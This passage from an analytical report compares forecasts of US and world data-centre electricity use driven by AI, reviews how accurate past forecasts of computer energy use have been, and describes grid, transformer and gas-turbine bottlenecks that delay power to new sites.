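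Nobody has estimated how likely each input is, so even the narrower range has no probability attached to it. The inputs also probably depend on one another. If chips became scarce, owners would keep old ones longer and run them harder, so the lower bound, which combines fewer chips with early retirement and less busy training servers, is unlikely. In a boom, companies might well buy more chips, keep them longer and run them harder, so the upper bound is more plausible.

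### The spread between models

Published forecasts differ much more than Berkeley Lab's scenarios do. Masanet cites an EPRI summary of nine recent projections for the United States in 2030, which run from 235 TWh to over 1,000 TWh. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, found a similar range, with Boston Consulting Group's forecast the highest at over 1,050 TWh.

Some of the apparent spread comes from mixing up years. The World Resources Institute lists Berkeley Lab's older range of 325 to 580 TWh as a projection for 2030, but Shehabi and colleagues made it for 2028. In Berkeley Lab's newer central case, electricity use grows from 464 TWh in 2028 to 649 TWh in 2030. Getting the year wrong by two can therefore introduce an error of up to 40%, nearly as large as the gap between Berkeley Lab and the IEA.

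The gap between Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh and the IEA's 426 TWh is the most instructive one because both forecasts start from shipments. The ratio is 1.52, and its natural logarithm is 0.42. Slightly different estimates for 2024 (192 and 183 TWh) account for 0.05 of the 0.42. The other 0.37, or 89% of the gap, comes from growth. Berkeley Lab projects that American use will grow 3.4-fold in six years, while the IEA projects 2.3-fold growth.

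The difference can't be split further with the same precision, because the IEA's online outlook doesn't divide its American total into servers, rated power and draw fraction. Worldwide, the IEA's 2025 projection has the electricity use of accelerated servers growing by 30% a year, or 4.8-fold between 2024 and 2030, and supplying almost half of a total increase of 530 TWh. Together, these figures imply that accelerated servers use about 320 TWh worldwide in 2030. Berkeley Lab's central case has AI servers using about 357 TWh in the United States alone. Berkeley Lab's category includes some AI servers without accelerators, but these use little power, so the comparison supports Smith and colleagues' view that the shipment outlook is the main difference.

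The difference in shipments may be larger than the totals suggest. The IEA built on an earlier version of Berkeley Lab's method, which assumed twice the utilization for inference servers that Smith and colleagues now assume for 2030. The IEA may have used a different value, but if it kept the older one, each of its servers would draw about a fifth more power than Berkeley Lab's, and it would need correspondingly fewer servers to reach its total.

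The forecasters also treat shortages differently. The IEA adjusts industry shipment projections for supply constraints. In its 2026 update, it left its 2030 world total almost unchanged at 950 TWh despite booming investment, because it thought bottlenecks made the more aggressive near-term outcomes less likely. Smith and colleagues don't model changes in supply chains, regulation or the availability of grid power. They take IDC's shipment figures and count every server as installed and switched on. Some of the 223 TWh gap between the two forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about whether the electricity system can keep up.

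EPRI publishes enough data to separate the factors in its forecast. Blanford and colleagues give the nominal IT capacity at each end of the range, and Masanet gives the IT equipment's electricity use, which is 295 TWh in the Low scenario and 612 TWh in the High scenario.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ Low | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal IT capacity | 56 GW | 132 GW | 2.36 | +0.86 |
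| Average IT power as a share of that capacity | 60% | 53% | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Electricity use | 383 TWh | 793 TWh | 2.07 | +0.73 |

Differences in completion rates alone would make EPRI's range slightly wider, but a lower power draw relative to capacity in the High scenario narrows it. The draw is probably lower because more of that scenario's sites would have opened recently and would still be filling with servers. Although EPRI's and Berkeley Lab's ranges look alike on a chart, EPRI's includes almost no uncertainty about how hard the equipment works, while Berkeley Lab's includes none about whether the buildings open. A forecast that included both uncertainties would need a wider range than either.

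Whether forecasters count buildings or servers matters less than their inputs and the date of the forecast. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) puts data centres at 13% of US electricity in its Medium scenario, which works out at about 580 TWh. Berkeley Lab's forecast of 649 TWh is 12% higher, although one counted buildings and the other counted servers. Berkeley Lab and the IEA used much the same method, but their forecasts are 52% apart. EPRI and BloombergNEF both raised their figures sharply in 2026, but newer forecasts aren't always higher, since the highest projection in the range, from Boston Consulting Group, appears to date from 2024.

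Outsiders can't do this kind of attribution for most of the other forecasts in this comparison. BloombergNEF, S&P Global and Gartner publish totals, and sometimes capacity, but not a full set of figures for the number of chips, their rated power, the fraction of that power they draw, and overheads.

### Do chip sales and electricity use tell the same story?

Forecasts can also disagree about the recent past. Epoch AI tracks the world's AI chips and the IEA tracks electricity use, and their growth rates should roughly match after adjusting for chip efficiency. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If chips do 40% more computations per joule each year, their power use should have grown about 2.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.4). The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres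 grew 1.5-fold in 2025.

The efficiency figure is unlikely to be the problem. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for IT power every ten months. Capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which implies an efficiency gain of 43% a year. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, which implies an annual gain of about a third.

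Part of the mismatch comes from comparing different years. The 3.3-fold rate is an average that includes the surge in sales after ChatGPT's release, and growth was already slower in 2025.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Implied growth in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Computing power (Epoch AI) | 2025 | 3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Computing power (Epoch AI) | Year to late 2026 | 2.6-fold | 1.9-fold |
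| Power capacity of purpose-built AI sites (IEA) | 18 months to early 2026 | – | 2.1-fold |
| Electricity use of AI-focused data centres (IEA) | 2025 | – | 1.5-fold |

Using the right year brings Epoch's rate down from 2.4 to 2.1, which still leaves most of the gap.

Chips that owners have bought but not yet switched on could explain only some of the disagreement. If every chip waited six months for power, electricity use would lag sales by six months but grow at the same rate. Growth in electricity use falls behind only when the share of chips waiting increases. To reduce growth from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold, the share of chips in use would have to drop from, say, 95% to 68% in one year. More than half of the chips sold that year would then have sat unused, which seems unlikely when companies were competing to buy them.

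A falling draw fraction explains even less. Berkeley Lab puts the decline at less than 2% a year, but closing the gap would take a decline of nearly 30% in a single year.

The most likely explanation is that the two organisations are counting different things. In slides from June 2026, the IEA projects that electricity use by AI-optimised data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by conventional data centres grows by 40%. Given its totals of 485 TWh for 2025 and 950 TWh for 2030, AI-optimised data centres would have used about 170 TWh in 2025. Its projection of about 465 TWh for them in 2030 implies 155 TWh in 2025, so the 2025 figure lies between the two. If use grew by 50% to reach that level, it rose by 52 to 56 TWh in one year.

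The chips that Epoch counts had a combined rated power of about 5 GW at the end of 2024 and just under 12 GW a year later. If growth was steady, they averaged roughly 3.4 GW during 2024 and 7.9 GW during 2025. Each gigawatt of chips comes with 0.74 GW of other IT equipment. At Berkeley Lab's draw fraction of 40% and PUE of 1.145, the chips and equipment together would have used about 32 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. At a draw fraction of 65%, the average in the H100 training tests, the increase would have been about 52 TWh.

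In terawatt-hours, the IEA's growth is enough to account for Epoch's chips, and it may even be a little fast. It looks slow as a percentage because the IEA starts from a much larger base. The chips Epoch counts would have used only 23 to 38 TWh in 2024, while the IEA's AI-focused data centres used more than 100 TWh. Most of the IEA's category that year must have been something else, perhaps older accelerators and conventional equipment in the same buildings. The IEA's satellite tracking of a narrower group, the newest sites designed specifically for AI, supports this reading. It found that their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, or grew about 2.1-fold a year, which matches Epoch's rate for 2025.

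Projected growth also depends on the size of the base. Tripling by 2030 means growth of about 25% a year. If Epoch's chips used about 73 TWh of the 155 TWh in 2025, the midpoint of the estimates at the two draw fractions, and the rest of the category stays flat, the chips' use would have to grow fivefold by 2030, or about 40% a year, for the category to triple. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that AI's power demand in the United States could rise from 5 GW to over 50 GW by 2030. Much of the difference between this tenfold rise and the IEA's threefold one comes from the narrower starting point.

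### Ranking the assumptions for 2028, 2030 and 2035

How much an assumption matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. The table below gives the ratio between the estimates of AI's electricity use that result from a lower and a higher value of each input. Informed people have defended or could defend both values. The growth rates apply from 2026, and the base case assumes that server shipments rise steadily from IDC's figure for 2024 to its figure for 2030.

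| Assumption | Lower value | Higher value | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in shipments of accelerated servers | 20% a year | 40% a year | 1.14 | 1.47 | 3.2 |
| Inference utilization and idle power | 20% | 30% | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Service life | 4 years | 5 years | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| PUE of sites with AI servers | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Power per unit of silicon | Constant | Up 3% a year | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

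For 2028, the draw fraction is the largest source of disagreement. Chip sales matter less because, by the end of 2026, makers will have sold about half of the accelerated servers that Berkeley Lab's method would count as running at the end of 2028. Delays in opening data centres matter about as much as the draw fraction. If every new site opened a year late, Berkeley Lab's total for 2028 would fall by about a fifth, to its 2027 level. More efficient chips would make little difference by then. Wilson, who led EPRI's study, told Marshall that a much more efficient server would have to scale up very quickly to affect power demand through 2028.

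By 2030, the number of chips in operation matters most. Only about 13% of the accelerated servers in the 2030 count will have been sold by the end of 2026. The 1.47 ratio in the table may understate the uncertainty, since 40% growth is well below the recent pace. EPRI's completion rates give a wider range, 2.4-fold in capacity. The ratios for shipments and completion rates shouldn't be multiplied, because chips need buildings to run and the scarcer of the two limits the total. The draw fraction matters second most, and service life, PUE and power per unit of silicon matter considerably less.

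For 2035, the growth of the fleet matters far more than any other assumption. If chips last five years, none of those running in 2035 exist yet. AI would use more than three times as much electricity that year if the fleet grew 40% a year than if it grew 20%. No shipment forecast reaches that far, so forecasters have to start from demand for computing, and chip efficiency matters again. If efficiency improved 40% a year from 2026 to 2035 instead of 30%, the electricity needed for a given amount of computing in 2035 would be almost halved.

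The IEA's 2025 scenarios suggest that adoption and bottlenecks matter more than efficiency, even over ten years. Its central case has data centres using about 1,200 TWh worldwide in 2035. Stronger progress on efficiency lowers that to 970 TWh, while faster adoption and fewer bottlenecks raise it to over 1,700 TWh. Slower adoption and local bottlenecks lower it to about 700 TWh. BloombergNEF's newer forecast for the same year, 2,354 TWh, is above the IEA's range.

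A narrow range for a distant year doesn't mean that the forecaster is more certain. The EIA projects that US servers alone will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, according to OK Energy Today. The top of that range is 1.8 times the bottom, a smaller ratio than EPRI's for 2030. According to Utility Dive, the higher case assumes that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050, with no efficiency gains beyond historical trends. In Berkeley Lab's central case, US servers use about 425 TWh in 2030, almost as much as the EIA's lower figure for 2050. The EIA says the lower case models current laws and regulations and warns against treating it as the most likely outcome.

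### Missing data and unknown futures

Some of these disagreements are about equipment that is already running. Companies know how much power their inference servers and cooling use and how soon they scrap old chips, but they publish little of this. Nobody yet knows how many chips companies will buy in 2029, or how many of the sites now in early planning will open.

Based on the ranges in the table, the draw fraction, service life and PUE account for about 70% of the combined spread (adding logarithms) for 2028, half for 2030 and a quarter for 2035. Better disclosure could therefore improve a 2028 forecast a great deal but a 2035 forecast only a little. This split is rough, because we can't measure today how busy servers will be once agents do more of the work, or how long owners will keep chips that don't exist yet.

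Estimates of US data centres' total electricity use in 2024 range from 177 to 192 TWh. The range is narrow despite the uncertainty about AI because conventional computing made up most of the total. If AI used 20% of the electricity, a 28% error in its draw fraction would have changed the 2024 total by less than 6%. The same error changes Berkeley Lab's 2030 total by 21%, because AI's share is much larger by then.

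Estimates of AI's electricity use in 2025 vary far more. Gartner estimates about 147 TWh worldwide, including cooling, and the IEA estimates 155 to 170 TWh for AI-focused data centres. The chips that Epoch counts would have used 55 to 90 TWh, depending on the draw fraction. These figures cover different sets of equipment, and nobody has published a count that would reconcile them. A forecaster who multiplies one organisation's starting level by another's growth rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two before making any assumption about the future. For example, applying Epoch's growth rate for chips to the IEA's base would treat the older and conventional equipment in that base as if it were growing at the same rate.

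Estimates of electricity use in 2026 should clarify part of the disagreement about 2030. Berkeley Lab's central case has American data centres using 22% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and a further 29% more in 2026, reaching about 302 TWh that year. The IEA's 2025 projection is 426 TWh in 2030, which implies only about 242 TWh in 2026 if demand grows at a steady rate. About half of the 2030 gap between the two forecasts, measured in logarithms, would therefore already exist in 2026. An estimate for 2026 near either figure would be good evidence about which forecaster judged shipments better, although it would take time to settle because IDC revises its counts of past shipments.

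## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Past forecasts of computers' electricity use have been both too high and too low. The largest errors were overestimates, usually because the forecaster assumed too much power per device or too little progress in efficiency. Forecasts were too low when companies started buying a kind of server that the forecaster had left out.

### The internet and half the grid

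In May 1999 the columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used about 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity. Including other computers and the factories that made them, they put the share at about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid would power the digital economy within ten years. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute with energy researchers that followed.

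Huber and Mills assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and elsewhere put a computer and monitor at about 150. The error in annual electricity use was smaller, because Huber and Mills assumed the machine ran only 12 hours a week, while office computers stay on much longer. They arrived at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although 12 hours a week at 1,000 watts gives 624. The researchers' average for an office computer, monitor and printer was a constant 60 watts, or 526 kilowatt-hours a year. The researchers also thought Huber and Mills had counted twice as many business computers as existed. Together, those two errors would make an estimate for business computers almost four times too high.

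In *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) reported that correcting all of Mills's assumptions cut the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of the US total. All office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, came to about 3% instead of 13%. As a check that needed no assumptions about computers, Koomey noted that US electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995, but by only 2.1% a year after that, when internet use took off. A 2002 RAND study, summarized on Berkeley Lab's *Energy End-Use Forecasting* page, called a 50% share completely implausible and projected less than 5% for office and communications equipment.

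Data centres used 1.5% of US electricity in 2006 and 4.7% in 2024, so even with AI they use far less than half. Huber and Mills were right that electricity use would grow, though. US data centres' use nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005.

### From doubling to flat, and back to growth

The next forecasting error came from assuming that data centre electricity use would keep doubling every five years. In 2007 Berkeley Lab told Congress that US data centres had used 61 TWh in 2006, twice as much as five years earlier. Shehabi (2025) recalls in the slides *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report* that another doubling, to about 122 TWh by 2011, seemed possible. But use grew by only 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by 4% from 2010 to 2014. Growth slowed because servers drew less power while idle, virtualization let one machine do the work of several, and PUE fell as work moved to hyperscale sites.

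Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected that the nearly flat trend in US data centre electricity use would continue, with use rising from an estimated 70 TWh in 2014 to 73 TWh in 2020. It projected 40% more servers in 2020 than in 2010, but calculated that efficient practices would save 620 TWh over the decade (Berkeley Lab, 2016). That is an average of 62 TWh a year, nearly as much as data centres were using.

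The forecast was accurate for about two years. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that electricity use stayed near 60 TWh until 2016, reached 76 TWh in 2018 and exceeded all of the 2016 scenarios from 2018 to 2020. If use had grown at a constant rate from 2018 to their 2023 estimate of 176 TWh, it would have been about 106 TWh in 2020. The true figure was probably nearer 100 TWh, because growth was accelerating.

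The forecast implied about 72 TWh for 2018, only 5% below the later estimate, but it came that close because two errors nearly cancelled. Its starting point was 10 TWh too high, and its growth rate was far too low. Shehabi and colleagues traced the high starting point partly to a few very large servers. The 2016 team had extended a trend in those machines' power over many years and ended up with wattages that no manufacturer's servers ever reached.

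Shehabi and colleagues say the 2016 scenarios projected low growth because they left out AI. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also estimate that AI servers with accelerators used less than 2 TWh in 2017. Total use rose by about 16 TWh between 2016 and 2018, so conventional servers probably caused most of the early growth. AI became the larger cause later, and over the whole period from 2014 to 2023, accelerated servers added about 40 TWh and conventional servers nearly 30 TWh.

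### Projections from internet traffic

Global forecasts went wrong in a different way. Mytton and Ashtine reviewed 258 estimates in *Sources of data center energy estimates*. The highest projection for 2030 was 8,253 TWh, from a 2015 paper by Andrae and Edler. That is seven to nine times as much as the IEA and Gartner now expect. The paper used extrapolation, scaling up an estimate for one year with a measure of demand, in this case internet traffic.

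The weak assumption was about how much electricity each unit of traffic would need. Andrae and Edler limited efficiency gains to 5% a year from 2022. They did not explain the figure, and their sources were online magazine articles. Mytton and Ashtine also show how such an assumption spreads. Andrae and Edler adapted scenarios from a 2013 paper. The Shift Project, a French think tank, adopted their method in 2019, and many newspapers reported its results.

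*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) tested the claims by counting equipment instead. Its abstract describes several often-cited analyses as simplistic. According to a summary of the findings in *How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020), internet traffic grew more than tenfold between 2010 and 2018 and the number of applications running on servers more than sixfold, but data centres' electricity use rose by only 6%, to about 205 TWh. The electricity used per application must have fallen by more than 80%. The new total also showed that some claims were impossible, including a widely repeated figure for the emissions from watching Netflix. That figure was based on the data centres behind Netflix using 370 TWh a year, almost twice the total for all the data centres in the world.

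The recalibration was right about the past, but its projection was too low. It projected that world use would reach only 209.6 TWh in 2023 if trends at the time continued. Smith and colleagues' estimates imply that the United States alone used about 168 TWh that year, which would leave only about 40 TWh for all other countries. The IEA's figures imply about 415 TWh for the world in 2024, so 2023 was probably around 360 TWh. AI servers were again the missing factor. Masanet and Lei had warned in 2020 that AI might outpace efficiency gains later in the decade, but the projection didn't include this effect.

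### Forecasts made since 2024

In January 2024 the IEA's *Electricity 2024* report forecast demand of 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a central case of just over 800. The top of the range became the best-known figure. It is more than twice the 485 TWh that the IEA estimates for 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different years and only the forecast included cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA expected to use about 160 TWh in 2026.

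Without the 160 TWh for cryptocurrency, the IEA's range is roughly 460 to 890 TWh, with a central case of 640. Gartner forecasts 565 TWh for 2026, so the upper figure is likely to be almost 60% too high and the central one about 13% too high. The main error was in the growth rate. The IEA's starting point for 2022 was about 350 TWh without cryptocurrency, and reaching the upper figure would have taken growth of 26% a year, twice the 13% that would lead to Gartner's total. The totals don't show whether the excess came from too many servers or too much power per server.

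Berkeley Lab's 2024 report was also slightly high. Smith and colleagues now estimate 192 TWh for the United States in 2024, at the low end of the earlier report's range, and have cut their estimate for 2023 by about 4%. The estimates fell because IDC counted fewer GPU shipments and Smith and colleagues now assume lower inference utilization.

Yet Smith and colleagues' new projection for 2028, 464 TWh, is close to the middle of the old range of 325 to 580 TWh. The two forecasts agree partly by luck, because custom chips, which the 2024 report left out, and 20% more server shipments in 2028 offset those two reductions.

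According to Utility Dive, BloombergNEF estimates that US data centres had over 47 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2025, 16% more than it had forecast. That implies a forecast of about 40 GW. The gap was largest in Texas, which had 8.9 GW against a forecast of 7.4 GW. BloombergNEF has also raised its forecast for 2035, from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December (Axios, 2025) and 194 GW in July 2026. Nobody can yet say which of the three is the most accurate, since a revision shows only that the forecaster has new information.

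The IEA's April 2025 projection has been the most accurate so far. It projected that data centres' electricity use worldwide would grow from about 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or about 15% a year. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts actual growth that year at 17%. Steady growth at 15% would have given about 476 TWh in 2025, 2% below the 485 TWh reported in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This is a weak test, because it covers only one year and the IEA produced both the projection and the figures used to check it.

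The IEA's projection for the United States looks less accurate. At a steady rate, it implies that data centres' electricity use would increase by 28 TWh in 2025. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that US electricity use grew by 2% that year and that data centres accounted for around half of the increase, or about 40 TWh. That is close to the 42 TWh in Berkeley Lab's central case. Both the 2% and the half are rounded, so the increase from data centres could have been as low as 30 TWh, but this is still early evidence for Berkeley Lab's higher US forecast.

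The table compares these forecasts with later estimates. Figures for the IEA's 2024 forecast leave out cryptocurrency.

| Forecaster | What it covers | Forecast | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ later estimate | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | US internet, 1998 | 290 TWh | 36 TWh | 8 | Power and number of devices |
| Berkeley Lab, 2007 (trend continued) | US, 2011 | 122 TWh | 68 TWh | 1.8 | Idle power, utilization, PUE |
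| Andrae and Edler, 2015 (highest case) | World, 2030 | 8,253 TWh | 950–1,200 TWh (current forecasts) | 7–9 | Electricity per unit of traffic |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US, 2020 | 73 TWh | About 100 TWh | 0.7 | Number of servers, no AI servers |
| Masanet and colleagues, 2020 | World, 2023 | 210 TWh | About 360 TWh | 0.6 | No surge in AI servers |
| IEA, 2024 (upper case) | World, 2026 | 890 TWh | 565 TWh (Gartner's forecast) | 1.6 | Growth rate |
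| IEA, 2024 (central case) | World, 2026 | 640 TWh | 565 TWh (Gartner's forecast) | 1.1 | Growth rate |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2024 | US, 2023 | 176 TWh | 168 TWh | 1.05 | GPU shipments, inference utilization |
| BloombergNEF | US capacity, end of 2025 | 40 GW | 47 GW | 0.86 | Number and size of new sites |
| IEA, 2025 | World, 2025 | 476 TWh | 485 TWh | 0.98 | – |

Huber and Mills's figure and Shehabi and colleagues' 176 TWh were estimates of current or recent use, so their errors were not forecasting errors.

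### The outcomes are estimates too

Almost all the later figures in the table come from models much like the ones that produced the forecasts, not from electricity meters. Mytton calls even the credible figures proxies. Gartner's and the IEA's figures for the world in 2025 differ by 8%. Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2014 was 70 TWh in its 2016 report and about 60 TWh in its 2024 report. A forecast that differs from the later figure by 10% may therefore be as accurate as one that matches it.

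Agreement between estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share data. Mytton and Ashtine found that 43% of the publications they reviewed relied on IDC, and some relied on it both directly and through another paper that used it. If IDC overcounts servers, several estimates that appear independent will all be too high. About a fifth of the sources behind the 258 estimates had broken links or too little detail to locate them.

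Ireland is one of the few places that measure data centres' electricity use. Its statistics office collects meter readings from the electricity network operator. The readings show that data centres' use rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. Ireland has unusually many large data centres, so its growth is a poor guide to the world's, but similar figures from larger countries would settle many of the disagreements in the table.

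### Do the errors lean one way?

Koomey has argued for more than 25 years that people overestimate the electricity used by computers. In *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, he makes this charge most directly against Mills, who he says "almost invariably" errs on the high side. In the 2000 rebuttal, Koomey found errors by factors of 4 to 25, all of them overestimates, whereas random errors would have included some underestimates.

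Forecasts that extrapolate from traffic or spending tend to be too high because they pick up the growth in demand but miss most of the efficiency gains. Shehabi and colleagues cite research showing that utilities' past forecasts also consistently overestimated both peak and average demand. Some forecasters have an interest in high numbers. Mills was science adviser to the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of a coal suppliers' association, and the *Forbes* article's headline began "Dig more coal". Alarming figures also spread more widely than dull ones, as the Netflix claim did.

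The evidence against Koomey is that recent forecasts, when wrong, have mostly been too low. The 2016 and 2020 forecasts by Berkeley Lab researchers and their collaborators, who included Koomey in 2020, were too low even though they were based on careful counts of equipment. BloombergNEF, which tracks individual projects, also forecast too little demand. Growth in US electricity use was evidence against Mills in 2000, but it now supports higher forecasts. It was more than three times as fast in 2025 as the average over the previous decade, and data centres were the largest single reason.

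Both sides are partly right because they are describing different factors. Forecasters have repeatedly assumed too much power per device. Huber and Mills did so for personal computers, the 2016 team for its largest servers, and the 2024 team for inference servers. But forecasters have underestimated how many servers companies would buy once a new use appeared, and how much more power the new kind of server would need. In 2025, US capacity exceeded BloombergNEF's forecast around the time Berkeley Lab lowered its estimates of past electricity use. These findings are consistent if companies are building more capacity than expected and using it less intensively.

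Forecasts have also tended to err by assuming that recent trends would continue. Those from 2007 extended a doubling and were too high, while those from 2016 and 2020 extended a plateau and were too low. Forecasts that extend the growth of 2023 to 2026 make the same assumption, and RAND's 327 GW for 2030 is the clearest example. Past forecasts don't show when the trend will change, and AI's growth could well last past 2030. But the errors above 1 in the table are much larger than those below it, so a forecast that needs rapid growth to continue for many years deserves more suspicion than one that is simply high.

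Forecasts have been much less accurate when they looked further ahead. The two forecasts for 2025 were within about 16% of later estimates, while the Berkeley Lab and Masanet figures made three to five years ahead were off by 30 to 80%. Shehabi thinks chip orders and sites under construction can support a forecast three or four years ahead, and that longer ones are "anyone's guess". A forecast for 2030 made in 2026 looks four years ahead, which is at the edge of that range.

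## How quickly can electricity supply reach new data centres?

A developer can build a data centre in one to three years, but the grid infrastructure to power it may take five to fifteen, as Mercer (2026) explains in *Why some data centers wait years for electricity*. A project with land, money and customers can still wait years to open. Some forecasts estimate how much electricity data centres would use if they could get it, and others estimate how much they will get.

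| Projection for 2030 | Result | How a shortage of electricity enters |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, US | 649 TWh | It doesn't: every server sold gets power |
| BloombergNEF chip-based case, US | About 160 GW | It doesn't |
| BloombergNEF base case, US | 118 GW | Historic build rates for planned sites |
| EPRI, US | 383–793 TWh | The share of planned sites that open |
| IEA, world | 950 TWh | Lower chip shipments, to allow for bottlenecks |

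The two kinds overlap. Buyers who expect to wait for power may already be ordering fewer chips, so Berkeley Lab's shipment data may already reflect part of the limit on power supply. EPRI's completion rates combine projects that fail for lack of power with those that fail for lack of customers.

Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* takes demand as given and models how the grid would meet it. Rhodium raised its growth rate for data-centre demand by 30%, which lifts data centres' share of US generation in 2030 from 10% to 14%. In the model, equipment backlogs and slow permits mean that hardly any extra power plants open by then. Existing gas and coal plants run for more hours instead and cover 55 to 85% of the additional demand. The country could therefore probably generate enough energy over a whole year, but it is harder to meet demand in the few peak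 hours and to build the wires to each site.

### Waiting for wires, transformers and turbines

Before a utility connects a large site, it simulates the grid at peak demand to see which lines and substations would overload and must then be upgraded. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, a May 2026 analysis by the insurer's economists, puts the wait for a connection at up to seven years in congested markets such as Northern Virginia. Power plants wait in a separate queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the grid operator to redo its studies for projects further back in the queue.

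Long-distance lines take even longer. Allianz estimates that projected demand would require about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year, ten times the current pace. A line can take a decade to complete, so most of the growth by 2030 will have to rely on lines that already exist or are well under way.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by a US government advisory council that buyers waited two to five years for a transformer, up from less than a year in 2020. In 2026 Allianz still described waits of several years for critical grid equipment. *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy, a German manufacturer, plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030.

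The same article gives Siemens Energy's lead time for gas turbines as three years or more. Its rival GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in mid-2026, up from 100 GW a quarter earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that lead times had reached six years. Wood Mackenzie put the world's manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW. If that is an annual figure, the backlogs of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone would take up all of the world's capacity for almost three years.

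A developer who ordered everything at the end of 2026 would be waiting until roughly these dates:

| Item | Reported wait | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre building | 1–3 years | 2027–2029 |
| Transformer | 2–5 years | 2028–2031 |
| Gas turbine | 3–6 years | 2029–2032 |
| Grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Up to 2033 |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years | 2031–2041 |

Orders that companies placed a few years ago largely determine what can open in 2027 and 2028. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, and more from 2028. In Berkeley Lab's central case, data centres' average demand grows by about 10 GW a year between 2026 and 2030, so new gas plants alone would not keep up at first.

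GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding gas turbine production, and the Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market, as Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. Regulated utilities say they will spend $1.1 trillion to support growth in electricity demand, according to The Information. Most of this will help after 2030, which is also when the IEA thinks demand could exceed its projection. But data centres won't get all the new turbines. Siemens Energy's executives say that many other industries are also ordering them, and that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

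### Gas turbines on site

The best-known data centre that generates its own power is the one Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024. It could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. The turbines cost far more to run than a large power plant, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

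Repeating this at scale is difficult. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a 100 MW site would need 130 to 170 MW of generators. The extra capacity is needed because some generators will be out of service at any time, and an AI site's load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. It also requires more turbines, which are in short supply. The IEA therefore doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for data centres at scale.

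For its 2026 report, the IEA checked the planned American projects by satellite and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. It projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030. If that range refers to installed generators, and owners install 50% more capacity than they need, the generators would meet 10 to 18 GW of demand. That is less than half of the 42 GW gap between BloombergNEF's base case and its chip-based case.

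Projects can also lose their financing. Latitude Media reported that shares in Fermi, a startup planning a huge gas-powered AI campus in Texas, fell 34% in one day in December 2025 after a prospective tenant cancelled a $150 million deal to help pay for construction.

### Batteries, solar power and old reactors

Batteries smooth the rapid swings in an AI site's load. The IEA thinks data centres worldwide could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Developers also use them to get a grid connection sooner, because a site that can run on batteries at peak hours puts less strain on the grid. Batteries run down after a few hours, though, so they can't replace a power plant.

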